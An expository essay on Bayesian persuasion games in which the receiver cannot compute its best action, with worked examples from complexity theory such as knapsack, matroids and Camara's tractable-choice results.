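# Persuading a Receiver Who Cannot Compute the Best Choice

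## Persuasion games and the three computations they require

A persuasion game models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender decides how much to reveal, and the receiver then chooses an action that both care about. The sender cannot pay, threaten or command the receiver, and so can influence the choice only through information. Economists have applied such models to bank stress tests, school grades, advertising and the placement of speed patrols. Nearly all of that work assumes that the receiver, after forming beliefs, picks the best available action. This assumption is harmless when there are only two actions. But when an action is a bundle of goods, a route through a network or a portfolio, the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of parts, and finding the best one can be infeasible even for a receiver whose beliefs are exactly right.

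### The standard model

Most of the literature builds on the model that Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out. Play runs as follows.

1. Sender and receiver share a prior μ₀(ω), the probability of each state of the world ω.
2. The sender commits to a signaling scheme π, a public rule that gives, for each state ω, the probability π(m | ω) of each message m.
3. Nature draws the state, and the scheme produces a message.
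4. The receiver sees the message and forms a posterior by Bayes' rule: μₘ(ω) = μ₀(ω) π(m | ω) / Σ_ω′ μ₀(ω′) π(m | ω′).
5. The receiver takes a best response, the action a with the highest expected utility Σ_ω μₘ(ω) u(a, ω). If two actions tie, the receiver takes the one the sender prefers.

The sender has a separate utility v(a, ω) and chooses π to maximize its expected value. Bayes' rule limits the sender only by requiring that the posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, average to the prior. The sender therefore cannot make the receiver more optimistic on average, but can choose how the receiver's optimism varies across messages.

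Commitment is the strong assumption here. The sender may not lie about the message or drop the scheme after seeing the state. Some institutions come close to this, such as a school with a published grading policy or a drug company that must register a trial before enrolling patients. Where commitment is missing, the model still has a use, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender's gain under commitment is at least as large as in any alternative communication game. (Their proof concerns a receiver who responds exactly.)

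*Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) illustrates the model with a seller of apples. The buyer believes that an apple is good with probability 1/3. Buying a good apple is worth +1 to the buyer, buying a bad one −1, and walking away 0. With no information, the buyer walks away because buying has expected utility 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If the seller discloses the quality of every apple, the buyer buys exactly the good ones, so an apple sells with probability 1/3.

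The seller can do better with a vaguer scheme. Suppose the seller labels every good apple "probably good", gives the same label to a bad apple with probability q, and labels the remaining bad apples "definitely bad". After "probably good", the posterior probability of a good apple is (1/3) / (1/3 + 2q/3) = 1 / (1 + 2q). Buying is a best response when this posterior is at least 1/2, which holds when q is at most 1/2. Yang and Zhang set q = 0.499 so that the buyer strictly prefers to buy, and the sale probability rises to 1/3 + (2/3)(0.499), or about 2/3. No scheme can exceed 2/3, because the buyer buys only if at least half of the apples with the same label are good, and only a third of all apples are good.

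The buyer knows the scheme and its purpose but still buys after the message "probably good", because buying is then barely the better choice. Full disclosure is worth 1/3 to the buyer in expectation, while the seller's best scheme is worth almost nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a prosecutor faces a court that knows only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's best investigation secures convictions 60 percent of the time.

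### Recommendations and obedience

The apple seller needs only two messages, one for each action, and in general a sender never needs more than one message per action. Suppose a scheme has several messages that all lead the receiver to buy. The sender can replace them with a single message, "buy". Buying was a best response to each of the old messages, and expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so buying is also a best response to the merged message. The same merging works for every action, so the sender can do as well as under any scheme by recommending actions that the receiver always follows. Economists call this the revelation principle. The argument requires exact best responses, so it fails for a receiver who settles for a choice that is only close to the best.

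The condition that makes a recommendation worth following is obedience. For every recommended action a and every alternative b,

Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(b, ω).

Obedience means that when the sender recommends a, no other action has higher expected utility for the receiver, given that recommendation. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, write the sender's problem as a linear program with one variable for each pair of state and action and one obedience constraint for each pair of actions.

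Their example of a financial adviser illustrates obedience. There are two stocks, and each is independently low, moderate or high with probability 1/3, with short-term returns of 0, 1 + ε and 2, where ε is a small positive number. The investor cares about short-term returns, while the adviser wants the investor to hold a moderate stock, the only type that does well in the long run. Under full disclosure, the investor picks the stock with the higher short-term return, which is moderate a third of the time. The adviser's best scheme recommends the moderate stock when exactly one is moderate, and otherwise recommends a stock at random. This scheme is obedient because following the advice is slightly better for the investor on average. When the recommendation is random, both stocks have the same expected return. When it is not, the recommended stock returns 1 + ε, while the other is equally likely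 to be low or high and returns 1 on average. Under this scheme, the investor holds a moderate stock five times in nine.

### Why information cannot hurt an exact receiver

However manipulative the scheme, a receiver who updates correctly and responds exactly is never worse off in expectation than with no message at all. The receiver could always ignore the message and take the action that was best under the prior. Choosing the best response to each message separately does at least as well:

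Σₘ Pr(m) maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | m] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, ω)].

Whitmeyer (2023) compares this to the free-disposal argument about wealth, in which more wealth is never worse because the owner could burn the excess. The guarantee has limits even for an ideal receiver. It holds only on average, and the apple buyer who trusts "probably good" still takes home a bad apple almost half the time. It also compares the scheme only with silence, which is a weaker benchmark than full disclosure.

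It also depends on the "max" on the left-hand side. A receiver who responds to a message by switching to an action that only looks better can end up worse off than if they had ignored it. This never happens in the standard theory. In the survey *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) calls the receiver's behavior "mechanical": the receiver applies Bayes' rule and then "simply selects" the maximizing action. The receiver therefore has to update beliefs and choose an action, while the sender has to find a good scheme or a persuasive set of facts. Any one of these three computations can be hard while the other two are easy.

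### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, whether or not they are quick to find. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but can be checked at a glance. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, and calling an NP-hard problem intractable relies on that belief.

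NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and as Mole points out, we often don't know how common worst cases are in ordinary life, where real receivers make their choices. It also concerns only exact solutions. A heuristic, which is a fast procedure that may not find the best answer, can still guarantee at least a fixed fraction of the best attainable value, such as 1/2, on every instance. This fraction is called its approximation ratio. Some NP-hard problems allow ratios arbitrarily close to 1, but for others even a modest ratio is NP-hard to achieve.

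### The sender's search

Most of the computational work on persuasion concerns the sender. Dughmi and Xu found that the sender can compute the best scheme in polynomial time when the payoffs of the different actions are independent draws from one distribution. When the draws are independent but come from different distributions, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, study a receiver who picks a path through a graph or a set of items under a structural constraint called a matroid. They prove that the sender's problem is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, even in some special cases. The hardness is in the sender's problem. With a matroid constraint, the receiver can easily find the best set by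 taking the most valuable items first.

Another version of the sender's problem has no signaling scheme. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) considers a sender who holds a collection of true facts, each of which rules out some possible worlds, and who may report any subset of them. The problem is to decide whether some subset raises the receiver's belief in a target claim to at least a threshold p. Wojtowicz claims that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed subset is quick, since it only requires finding the worlds consistent with all the reported facts and computing what share of their probability supports the claim. Finding such a subset is hard because each new fact can change how all the others bear on the claim. Wojtowicz takes this asymmetry as a partial explanation of why people accept arguments from others that they could in principle have put together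 themselves.

*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) showed that the original proof of hardness does not work. Wojtowicz tried to encode exact cover, an NP-complete problem that asks whether one can pick sets from a collection so that every element lies in exactly one of them. No two picked sets may overlap, but the encoding checks only that no element lies in all of them, which is a weaker condition. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} together cover the elements 1, 2 and 3, and no element lies in all three sets, so the encoding accepts them. But every pair overlaps, and no exact cover exists.

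Unless P equals NP, the encoding could not have been repaired while keeping its threshold of 1, because the problem is in P at that threshold. All the facts are true, so reporting another one can only rule out false possibilities. If any subset of the facts makes the claim certain, the full set does too, so the sender only needs to check whether reporting everything makes the claim certain. At lower thresholds this check can fail, because an additional fact may rule out possibilities that supported the claim.

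Grastien's replacement proof uses that trade-off. Each set in the exact cover puzzle becomes a fact. Reporting the fact removes one unfavorable world for each element of the set, along with some much less probable favorable worlds. To reach the threshold, the sender must remove every unfavorable world, so the reported sets must cover every element. The sender also misses the threshold if the report removes more favorable worlds than necessary, so no two reported sets can overlap. Persuasion by selected facts is therefore NP-hard in general, as Wojtowicz concluded.

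The receiver in this model only has to compute one conditional probability from the sender's report. Unlike a receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, it does not consider why the sender left other facts out. The result explains why good arguments can be hard to produce, but has no bearing on whether the receiver can act well on them.

### The receiver's updating and the receiver's choice

Updating is simple when the states fit in a short table, because computing the posterior then takes only a few multiplications and a division. It gets harder when a state consists of many linked variables, such as the condition of every part in a machine, because the table would need a row for every combination. Probabilistic inference of this general kind is NP-hard, as Mole notes, and a receiver who fails to update correctly acts on wrong beliefs.

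Choosing the best action can be intractable even when the receiver has the right beliefs. Suppose the apple buyer now fills a box from forty kinds of goods on a fixed budget. There are 2⁴⁰ possible bundles, more than a trillion. If the values of the goods simply add up, the buyer can quickly compute the posterior expected value of any one bundle by summing the expected values of its contents. But finding the best affordable bundle is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

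A greedy buyer, who takes the items with the highest expected value per unit of money first, can choose badly. For example, with a budget of 10, item A might cost 6 and have an expected value of 7, while B and C each cost 5 and have an expected value of 5. The buyer takes A, can't afford either of the others, and gets 7 instead of the 10 that B and C offer together. The greedy rule does far worse in other cases, and it has no positive approximation ratio. If every item is affordable on its own, the buyer can achieve a ratio of 1/2 by comparing the greedy bundle with the first item that did not fit and taking the better of the two. More elaborate algorithms get within any chosen fraction of the optimum but take longer to run.

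When the seller recommends a bundle, the buyer can verify its cost and expected value in seconds. But the recommendation is obedient only if no other affordable bundle has a higher expected value. The buyer could refute obedience with a single better bundle, but confirming it requires showing that none exists, which no fast algorithm can do on every instance unless P equals NP. Without the budget, the problem would be easy even with a trillion possible bundles, because the buyer would take every item with a positive expected value.

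## Which receiver choices are hard

A choice is easy when the receiver can discard nearly all the actions without looking at them, even if there are very many. Whether the receiver can do this depends on which combinations of parts are feasible and how the values of the parts combine. The last column of the table gives the best approximation ratio that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, assuming P ≠ NP.

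| Receiver's choice | Finding the exact best response | Guarantee within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The k best stocks, or one delegate per group (matroids) | Easy, by a greedy rule | 1 |
| The cheapest route through a network | Easy, by a shortest-path algorithm | 1 |
| The best bundle within a budget (knapsack) | NP-hard | Any fraction below 1 |
| k items whose benefits overlap (monotone submodular choice) | NP-hard | 1 − 1/e, about 0.63 |
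| The largest set of projects without a conflict (maximum independent set) | NP-hard | No constant fraction |
| One option from a list too long to read | Easy per option, but slow in total | None without reading most of the list |

When the receiver's utility from a bundle is the sum of its utilities from the bundle's parts, a message from the sender changes only the weights on those parts, not which bundles are feasible.

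### Easy choices among very many actions

An investor who must pick ten stocks out of forty has about 848 million portfolios to choose from. If only the total expected return matters, the investor can work out forty expected returns, sort them and take the top ten.

This rule works because the feasible portfolios form a matroid, the structure Fujii and Sakaue use for most of their model. A matroid is a collection of sets, called independent sets, with two properties. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set has fewer elements than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another independent set. Portfolios of at most k stocks form a uniform matroid. Committees with at most one member from each of several groups form a partition matroid. Sets of power lines that contain no closed loop form a graphic matroid, and the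 largest such sets are the grids that connect every customer without a redundant line.

A greedy rule finds the receiver's best independent set on any matroid with non-negative weights. It goes through the elements from most to least valuable and adds each one that keeps the set independent. To see why this works, suppose some other independent set did better. Rank both sets by value and find the first position, j, at which the other set has the more valuable element (or the greedy set has run out). The other set's first j elements outnumber the greedy rule's first j − 1 picks, so by the second property one of them could have joined those picks. That element is worth more than the greedy rule's j-th pick, if there is one, so the rule would have taken it.

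The second property fails under a budget. In the earlier knapsack example, {A} and {B, C} both fit the budget, but adding either B or C to A exceeds it. Choosing A first therefore rules out the better bundle, {B, C}, which cannot happen on a matroid.

Some choices are easy even though they lack matroid structure. A driver who wants the route with the lowest expected cost can't simply pick the cheapest roads, because they may not connect. But the cheapest route through a junction must begin with the cheapest route to that junction. Shortest-path algorithms can therefore work outward from the starting point, keeping only one best route to each junction.

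Small changes can make these easy cases hard. If each road also takes some time and the driver has a deadline, finding the cheapest route that meets the deadline is NP-hard, because the driver may need to keep track of many combinations of cost and time at each junction. A tourist who wants the most scenic route without passing any junction twice also faces an NP-hard problem.

### Hard choices and how closely a fast method can approach them

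NP-hard choices differ widely in how much a receiver loses by relying on a fast approximation. The knapsack problem is one of the mildest cases, because a receiver with a computer and enough time can get very close to the best value. Suppose a buyer wants at least 99 percent of the best attainable value. The buyer can round each item's value down to a multiple of a small unit, chosen so that the rounding errors total at most 1 percent of the value of the most valuable affordable item. Few distinct totals remain after rounding. The buyer goes through the items one at a time, keeps the cheapest bundle found so far for each total, and finally picks the highest total within the budget. Reducing the permitted error leaves more totals to track, but the running time still grows only polynomially in the number of items and the inverse of the error.

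Choices are harder when benefits overlap. Suppose a town can install k flood sensors, and a second sensor on the same river adds less than the first. Utility is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, and monotone if extra items never lower it. A natural rule is to repeatedly add the item with the largest extra benefit. At every step, adding all k items of the best set would close the whole gap in value between the current set and the best one, so at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e. The rule therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63 percent, and a polynomial-time algorithm with a better general guarantee would imply that P equals NP. The town's expected utility stays submodular whatever message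 a sender sends, because an average of submodular functions is submodular.

When items can conflict, the receiver loses even a modest guarantee. Suppose a foundation wants to fund as many projects as possible, but some pairs of projects exclude each other. This is the maximum independent set problem (here "independent" means free of conflicts, and the sets generally do not form a matroid). If projects differ in worth, a greedy foundation might take one worth 1.01 that conflicts with ninety-nine others worth 1 each, all compatible with one another. Better methods handle this case but fail on others. For n projects, achieving even a ratio of 1/n^0.99 on every instance is NP-hard, while funding a single project already achieves 1/n when all projects are worth the same. Some patterns of conflict are still easy. If projects conflict only because their dates overlap, the foundation can find the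 best schedule quickly by working through the calendar.

Long lists are hard for a different reason. The receiver does not have time to check every option, and the list has no structure that allows skipping. A home buyer who needs ten seconds to assess a listing would need about 116 days without sleep to assess a million. This choice is easy in the formal sense, because the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the list, so the time limit would remain even if P equaled NP. A buyer who inspects 100 of the million listings at random has one chance in 10,000 of seeing the best one. The best of the 100 will probably rank in the top few percent, which is good enough if the top few percent are much alike and poor if a single listing is worth far more than the others.

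### An easy receiver can leave the sender with a hard problem

Fujii and Sakaue's result that the sender's problem is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor concerns choices from the easy half of this classification. It holds for partition, uniform and graphic matroids and for paths, even when the utilities of both parties add up over the parts. (For paths, where both parties minimize costs, the corresponding result rules out any constant multiple of the lowest cost.)

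The partition case remains hard even when every group has only two members. The receiver then makes one yes-or-no choice per group, all based on a single message. For the sender, this is equivalent to sending a public message to a crowd in which each listener makes one such choice. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, had already proved that the crowd problem is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, even when the sender only wants to maximize the number of acceptances. For private messages and a monotone submodular objective, they give a polynomial-time scheme that achieves 1 − 1/e of the optimum, less an arbitrarily small error. The sender can't give a single receiver different information for each choice, so the harder public version applies.

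Fujii and Sakaue's hardness proof for uniform matroids starts from the NP-hard problem of distinguishing systems of linear equations where some solution satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where every candidate fails nearly all of them. They turn each equation into three stocks. The first always has an expected value of 1, the second has an expected value of 1 plus the equation's error, and the third 1 minus that error, where the posterior probabilities serve as the candidate solution. The receiver may hold as many stocks as there are equations, and the sender earns a commission only on stocks of the first kind.

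If the posterior satisfies an equation, the equation's three stocks are all worth exactly 1, and the receiver breaks the tie in the sender's favor. If the equation fails, either its second or its third stock is worth more than 1 and takes a place in the portfolio. The sender's payoff after a message is therefore the share of equations that the posterior satisfies. To do well, the sender has to find beliefs that solve most of the system, while the receiver only has to sort a list of numbers.

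The sender's problem becomes tractable on matroids when there are few states. With two states, a belief is a single probability. Each stock's expected value is a straight line as a function of that probability, and two different lines cross at most once. Forty stocks form 780 pairs, so their ranking changes at no more than 780 beliefs, giving at most 781 rankings. The receiver's greedy choice depends only on the ranking, so at most 781 of the 848 million portfolios can be a best response, leaving aside ties at the crossing points.

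The same argument works in higher dimensions. With d + 1 states, beliefs fill a d-dimensional space, and the beliefs that give two elements equal expected value form a flat boundary. With n elements, these boundaries cut the space into at most a constant multiple of n^(2d) cells, and the ranking of the elements is the same throughout each cell. Fujii and Sakaue's algorithm lists the cells, runs the greedy rule once in each, and solves the sender's linear program with only the resulting actions. For any fixed number of states, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with the number of states.

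The count relies on the assumption that utilities are non-degenerate, which excludes certain coincidences among them. For example, if the receiver picks one member from each of n pairs, and the two members of every pair are tied at the same belief, then all 2ⁿ selections are best responses at that belief. The assumption is mild because a small random change to the utilities would normally remove such a coincidence.

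For paths, this method fails even with two states. Fujii and Sakaue cite a 1983 result by Carstensen that the number of routes that are shortest for some belief can reach n^(Ω(log n)), which outgrows every fixed power of n. A driver with a given belief can still find the shortest route quickly, but the sender can't list all the routes the driver might take as beliefs vary. Fujii and Sakaue leave open whether another method would work for paths. They obtain further algorithms by relaxing obedience, requiring only that following the advice beat acting on the prior.

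### Choices that interact under uncertainty

A receiver's choice can be hard even when no budget or conflict restricts it, because its parts interact. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies a person who makes n decisions, each from its own short menu of lotteries, and who may combine the options freely. The model has no sender, but the person must maximize expected utility under given beliefs, as a receiver must after a message in a persuasion game.

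A choice between fruit lotteries shows how decisions can interact. For each of two fruits, a person chooses whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if the same coin lands tails. The person can eat only one fruit before the other spoils. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees something to eat, while choosing the same side for both succeeds only half the time. Someone who considers each decision separately sees two equally good lotteries and misses that the combination matters. With n decisions and k options in each, there are kⁿ combinations, but the description of the menu grows only in proportion to n.

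Camara's axiom of computational tractability applies to the person's whole rule for choosing, which must produce a choice from every menu. The rule is strongly tractable if some algorithm can carry it out in a number of steps at most polynomial in the length of the menu's description. This requirement is very permissive. It allows impractical running times, such as one proportional to the hundredth power of that length, and excludes only rules that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can follow in polynomial time.

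Camara calls a rule rational if it always maximizes expected utility for some continuous utility function, and symmetric if relabeling the decisions makes no difference. The first theorem then states that if P does not equal NP, every rational, strongly tractable and symmetric rule reveals a utility function that is additively separable, symmetric and efficiently computable. Additively separable means that

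u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Maximizing a function of this form is the same as narrow choice bracketing, or making each decision without regard to the others. Conversely, if a utility function is additively separable and efficiently computable, maximizing it is tractable on all menus that let the person combine options freely.

The proof turns MAX 2-SAT, an NP-hard logic puzzle, into a menu of lotteries. The puzzle is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses as possible, where each clause has the form "v₁ or not v₂". Suppose the person cares only about the largest payment received. For each variable, the person chooses between a "true" lottery and a "false" lottery, and nature draws one clause at random. A lottery pays 1 if its value satisfies the drawn clause, and 0 otherwise. The person then receives 1 exactly when at least one chosen value satisfies the clause,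 so expected utility is the share of clauses satisfied. Choosing the best combination of lotteries therefore solves the puzzle. For other symmetric utility functions, Camara adjusts the payments and shows that any departure from additive separability lets the menu encode either this puzzle or its minimizing counterpart, which is also NP-hard.

In a persuasion game, the drawn clause would be the state of the world. If the sender disclosed it, the receiver could easily solve the problem by taking the highest-paying option in each decision. Camara notes that making each decision separately is optimal on such menus whenever outcomes are certain and utility is increasing. The receiver's problem is hard here because the sender leaves the receiver uncertain about the state.

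An investor who cares only about total income has the utility function f(x₁ + … + xₙ), which is additively separable only if f is linear. If the investor is risk-averse, f is not linear, so by the theorem the investor cannot always maximize expected utility in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Narrow bracketing is also common in practice, and *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 68 to 78 percent of its experimental subjects as narrow bracketers. Camara's result shows that a rational and tractable rule must produce choices that look like narrow bracketing, but it doesn't show that people bracket because they lack computing power.

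Without symmetry, expected-utility maximization can still be tractable if the decisions interact only to a limited extent. A person choosing a city, a coat and sunscreen can work out the best coat and sunscreen for each city and then pick the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. To measure interaction, Camara draws a graph with one node per decision and a line between any two decisions whose utilities cannot be separated. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest graph, with every node linked to every other, that can be made from it by deleting nodes and merging connected ones. Camara shows that expected-utility maximization is tractable only if this number grows at most in proportion to log n. This result allows the algorithm advice that depends only on the length of the menu's description, and it relies on the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis, a stronger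 conjecture than P ≠ NP.

When a person's true utility involves more interaction than that, insisting on rational choice can greatly reduce expected utility. For example, a person might face 100 decisions and have utility equal to the square root of total income. In each decision, option G pays 1 in a state unique to that decision, which has probability 1/102. Option B pays 1 in two states shared by all the decisions, with total probability 2/102. A narrow bracketer always takes B because it is twice as likely to pay. All 100 payments then arrive together or not at all, so expected utility is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. Taking G every time yields a single payment with probability 100/102, for an expected utility of about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, the bracketer's expected utility is only 2 percent of what G would yield.

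Camara proves that for a large class of utility functions, including this one, the share of the optimum that any rational and tractable rule can guarantee shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows (under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP). A simple greedy rule always achieves at least half of the optimum. It makes the decisions in order, taking account of earlier choices and treating later ones as if they would add nothing. But the greedy rule does not maximize expected utility for any continuous utility function. A model of persuasion therefore cannot always treat a computationally limited receiver who chooses well as exactly maximizing some other utility function.

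### Do worst cases matter?

The hard choices in this classification are hard only in the worst case, which a given receiver may never meet. The knapsack problem, for example, is manageable when prices are in whole cents. With forty goods and a budget of 1,000 dollars, a computer can find the best bundle by filling in a table of about four million entries, one for each good and each possible amount of spending. Camara concedes that tractability places no limit on choice from a single fixed menu, because an algorithm can have the right answer built in. The same is true of any finite collection of menus.

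In the 2023 essay *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies that the objection is really to the definition of rationality. Suppose an algorithm needs one minute for 99 percent of inputs and a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and, if it had no answer yet, settle for a worse choice. This procedure is tractable, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. Similarly, in a persuasion game, obedience and the guarantee that information can't hurt the receiver both assume an exact best response to every message, so the theory doesn't cover a receiver who is right only 99 percent of the time.

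That reply shows that the theory has a gap, but not that the gap is large. The 99 percent also depends on how often each input comes up, which a sender may have some influence over. In one of Camara's examples, a holding company offers a share in its profits. Instead of describing each subsidiary's prospects plainly, it says that profits will be high if a certain traveling salesman problem has a route of a given length. The investor then has to solve that problem, which is NP-hard, to know what the share is worth. The company makes the investor's choice hard by how it describes the offer. A sender in a persuasion game usually has less power, because the receiver's options are fixed and the sender can change only the receiver's beliefs.

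A message can make the receiver's choice hard just by changing the receiver's beliefs. Suppose a buyer has a fixed allowance to spend on sealed crates. One crate contains a prize, each is equally likely to be the one, and unspent money is worthless to the buyer. Without a message, the buyer can simply take the cheapest crates until the money runs out. The seller knows where the prize is and commits to announcing "look to the expensive ones" with a probability equal to the price of the winning crate divided by the highest price. By Bayes' rule, each crate's chance of holding the prize after that announcement is proportional to its price. Every dollar spent then buys the same chance, so the best bundle is the one that comes closest to using up the allowance. Finding that bundle is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

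The total probability that the seller makes the announcement is the average price divided by the highest price. If no crate costs more than twice as much as another, this probability is at least one half. Subset-sum remains NP-hard under that restriction, so the seller has made a choice that was always easy for the receiver NP-hard at least half the time. When the seller stays silent, the cheaper crates are the more likely ones, and buying the cheapest first is still optimal.

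The example also shows that this power can be limited, because the buyer can still come within 1 percent of the best bundle in polynomial time, and can often find it exactly when prices are in whole cents. Larger losses require a problem in which even a good approximation is hard to find. Suppose a foundation can fund either a flagship project or a selection from forty smaller ones, each worth 1, some of which conflict with each other. The flagship is worth 100 or nothing with equal probability, so under the prior its expected value is 50, which is more than all the smaller projects combined. If the sender reveals that the flagship is worthless, the foundation has to find the largest conflict-free set among the other forty. Disclosure therefore makes the foundation's problem harder, whereas it made the problem in Camara's puzzle easy.

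No message can make an additive choice on a matroid hard, because the greedy rule finds the best choice for every posterior. Where hard instances exist, the sender can produce them only if the states allow it. With two states, the sender controls a single probability, and the posteriors must average to the prior across messages. The sender must also announce the scheme in advance, so if it has only a few messages, a receiver with enough time can work out the best response to each beforehand and look it up when the message comes.

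NP-hardness implies that every fast method fails on some instances, but not that those instances are common or that a sender can find them. To generate instances that are hard for nearly every method, a sender would need a problem that is hard on average. Cryptography relies on assumptions of this kind, which are stronger than P ≠ NP. A sender who knows which heuristic the receiver uses only needs to find beliefs under which that heuristic chooses badly.

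## Recommendations the receiver cannot check

To find the best obedient scheme, the sender solves the linear program

maximize Σ_ω Σ_a μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) v(a, ω)

subject to Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions a and b,

where the probabilities π(a | ω) are non-negative and sum to 1 in each state. With forty goods there can be about 10²⁴ obedience constraints.

To check a scheme with only a few recommendations, it is enough to test one obedience constraint per recommendation. For a given recommendation a, the constraints differ only in the alternative b, and dividing Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π(a | ω) u(b, ω) by the probability of the recommendation gives the expected utility of b under the posterior. The receiver's best response therefore violates obedience most if any alternative does, and if its constraint holds, they all hold. Finding a violated constraint, which computer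 scientists call the separation problem, is thus the receiver's own optimization problem.

A buyer with a budget can't always quickly confirm that a recommendation is obedient. Suppose the buyer has a budget of W, and every good has a whole-number price and is worth that price to the buyer. The seller adds an item that costs W and is worth W − ½, and recommends buying only that item. Any bundle of the other goods is worth what it costs, so a bundle within budget beats the recommendation only if it costs W. The recommendation is therefore obedient exactly when no bundle of the other goods costs W, and deciding whether one does is the subset-sum problem. Even an honest seller can't check the advice if they have no more computing power than the buyer.

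### Obedience relative to the receiver's own procedure

A receiver who can't find the best response still has some way of choosing, such as a greedy rule or ten minutes of computer time. Let H(μ) be the action that this procedure finds when the receiver's belief is μ, and let μ_a be the posterior after recommendation a. The receiver can work out the expected utility of both a and H(μ_a), and so can accept the advice whenever

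Σ_ω μ_a(ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ_a(ω) u(H(μ_a), ω).

This condition modifies ordinary obedience by replacing "every alternative" with the one alternative that the receiver finds. It is not a published result. If the procedure always finds a best response, the condition is the same as ordinary obedience. If the procedure has an approximation ratio of ρ, any advice that the receiver accepts is worth at least as much as H(μ_a), and therefore at least ρ times the best attainable value.

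A small knapsack problem shows what a sender can do under the weaker condition. A buyer can carry a total weight of 10. Item X weighs 6 and is worth 6.6 to the buyer. Items B1 and B2 weigh 5 and are worth 5 each. Item Y weighs 5 and is worth 4, and the seller earns a commission on it.

| Bundle | Weight | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| X, which the greedy rule finds | 6 | 6.6 |
| Y and B1, which the seller recommends | 10 | 9 |
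| B1 and B2, the best response | 10 | 10 |

The buyer's greedy rule ranks items by value per unit of weight, which is 1.1 for X, 1 for B1 and B2, and 0.8 for Y. The buyer takes X first, has no room for anything else, and stops at a value of 6.6. The seller then recommends "Y and B1". The buyer adds up the values, gets 9, and accepts. A buyer who could compute the best bundle would never buy Y, because replacing it with the other B item adds 1. The greedy buyer would accept Y even if it were worth only 1.6, since 5 + 1.6 equals the 6.6 that the buyer found alone (assuming that the buyer accepts ties). The buyer would then gain nothing from the advice and end up with about a third less than the best bundle offers.

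Whether the sale succeeds depends on the buyer's procedure. A buyer using the safer greedy rule, which also considers the first item that did not fit, compares X with a single B item and still stops at 6.6. But a buyer who runs the greedy rule once for each item, starting with that item already in the bag, finds B1 and B2 and rejects the advice. So does a buyer who starts with the seller's bundle and tries swapping one item at a time. On larger problems, such swaps can also get stuck below the optimum, but they force the seller to recommend a better bundle.

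The weaker condition also undermines the argument that a sender needs only one message per action. Suppose X is replaced by two items, X1 and X2, each weighing 6. In one state X1 is worth 6.6 and X2 is worth nothing, and in the other the values are reversed. The states are equally likely, and the other items are unchanged. If the seller reveals the state, the greedy buyer finds only the valuable X item, worth 6.6, and accepts the recommendation "Y and B1", worth 9. If the seller instead sends the single message "buy Y and B1" in both states, the buyer's belief stays at one half. X1 and X2 then have expected values of 3.3 each and fall to the bottom of the greedy ranking, so the buyer finds B1 and B2, worth 10, and rejects the recommendation. Merging messages is harmless with an exact receiver, but it changes the belief a heuristic receiver works from, and that receiver may then find something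 better than the recommendation.

In this example, disclosure also hurts the buyer, who gets 9 instead of the 10 they would have got without any message. The buyer can prevent this by computing H(μ₀), the choice under the prior, before any message arrives, and choosing it whenever it has a higher expected utility under the posterior than the other available options. This again guarantees that the buyer does no worse on average than without a message.

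### Advice that supplies computation

In the original example with a single item X, the buyer knows every weight and value from the start and could have evaluated "Y and B1" at any time. The recommendation changes no belief about the goods, so it would have no value to the receiver in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. It matters here because the seller's computation gives the buyer a bundle that the buyer's own search missed. The buyer is 2.4 better off than when acting alone and 1 worse off than with the best bundle.

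*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives the closest published account of what such help is worth. In its example, a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth a million dollars. Being told the first 20 digits of the combination cuts the number of combinations left to try from 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, to 2²⁰, about a million. If the decision maker has time for only 2²⁰ attempts, the expected payoff rises from about one dollar to a million dollars. In the usual analysis, however, those 20 digits are worth nothing, because they don't change the probability of any secret number.

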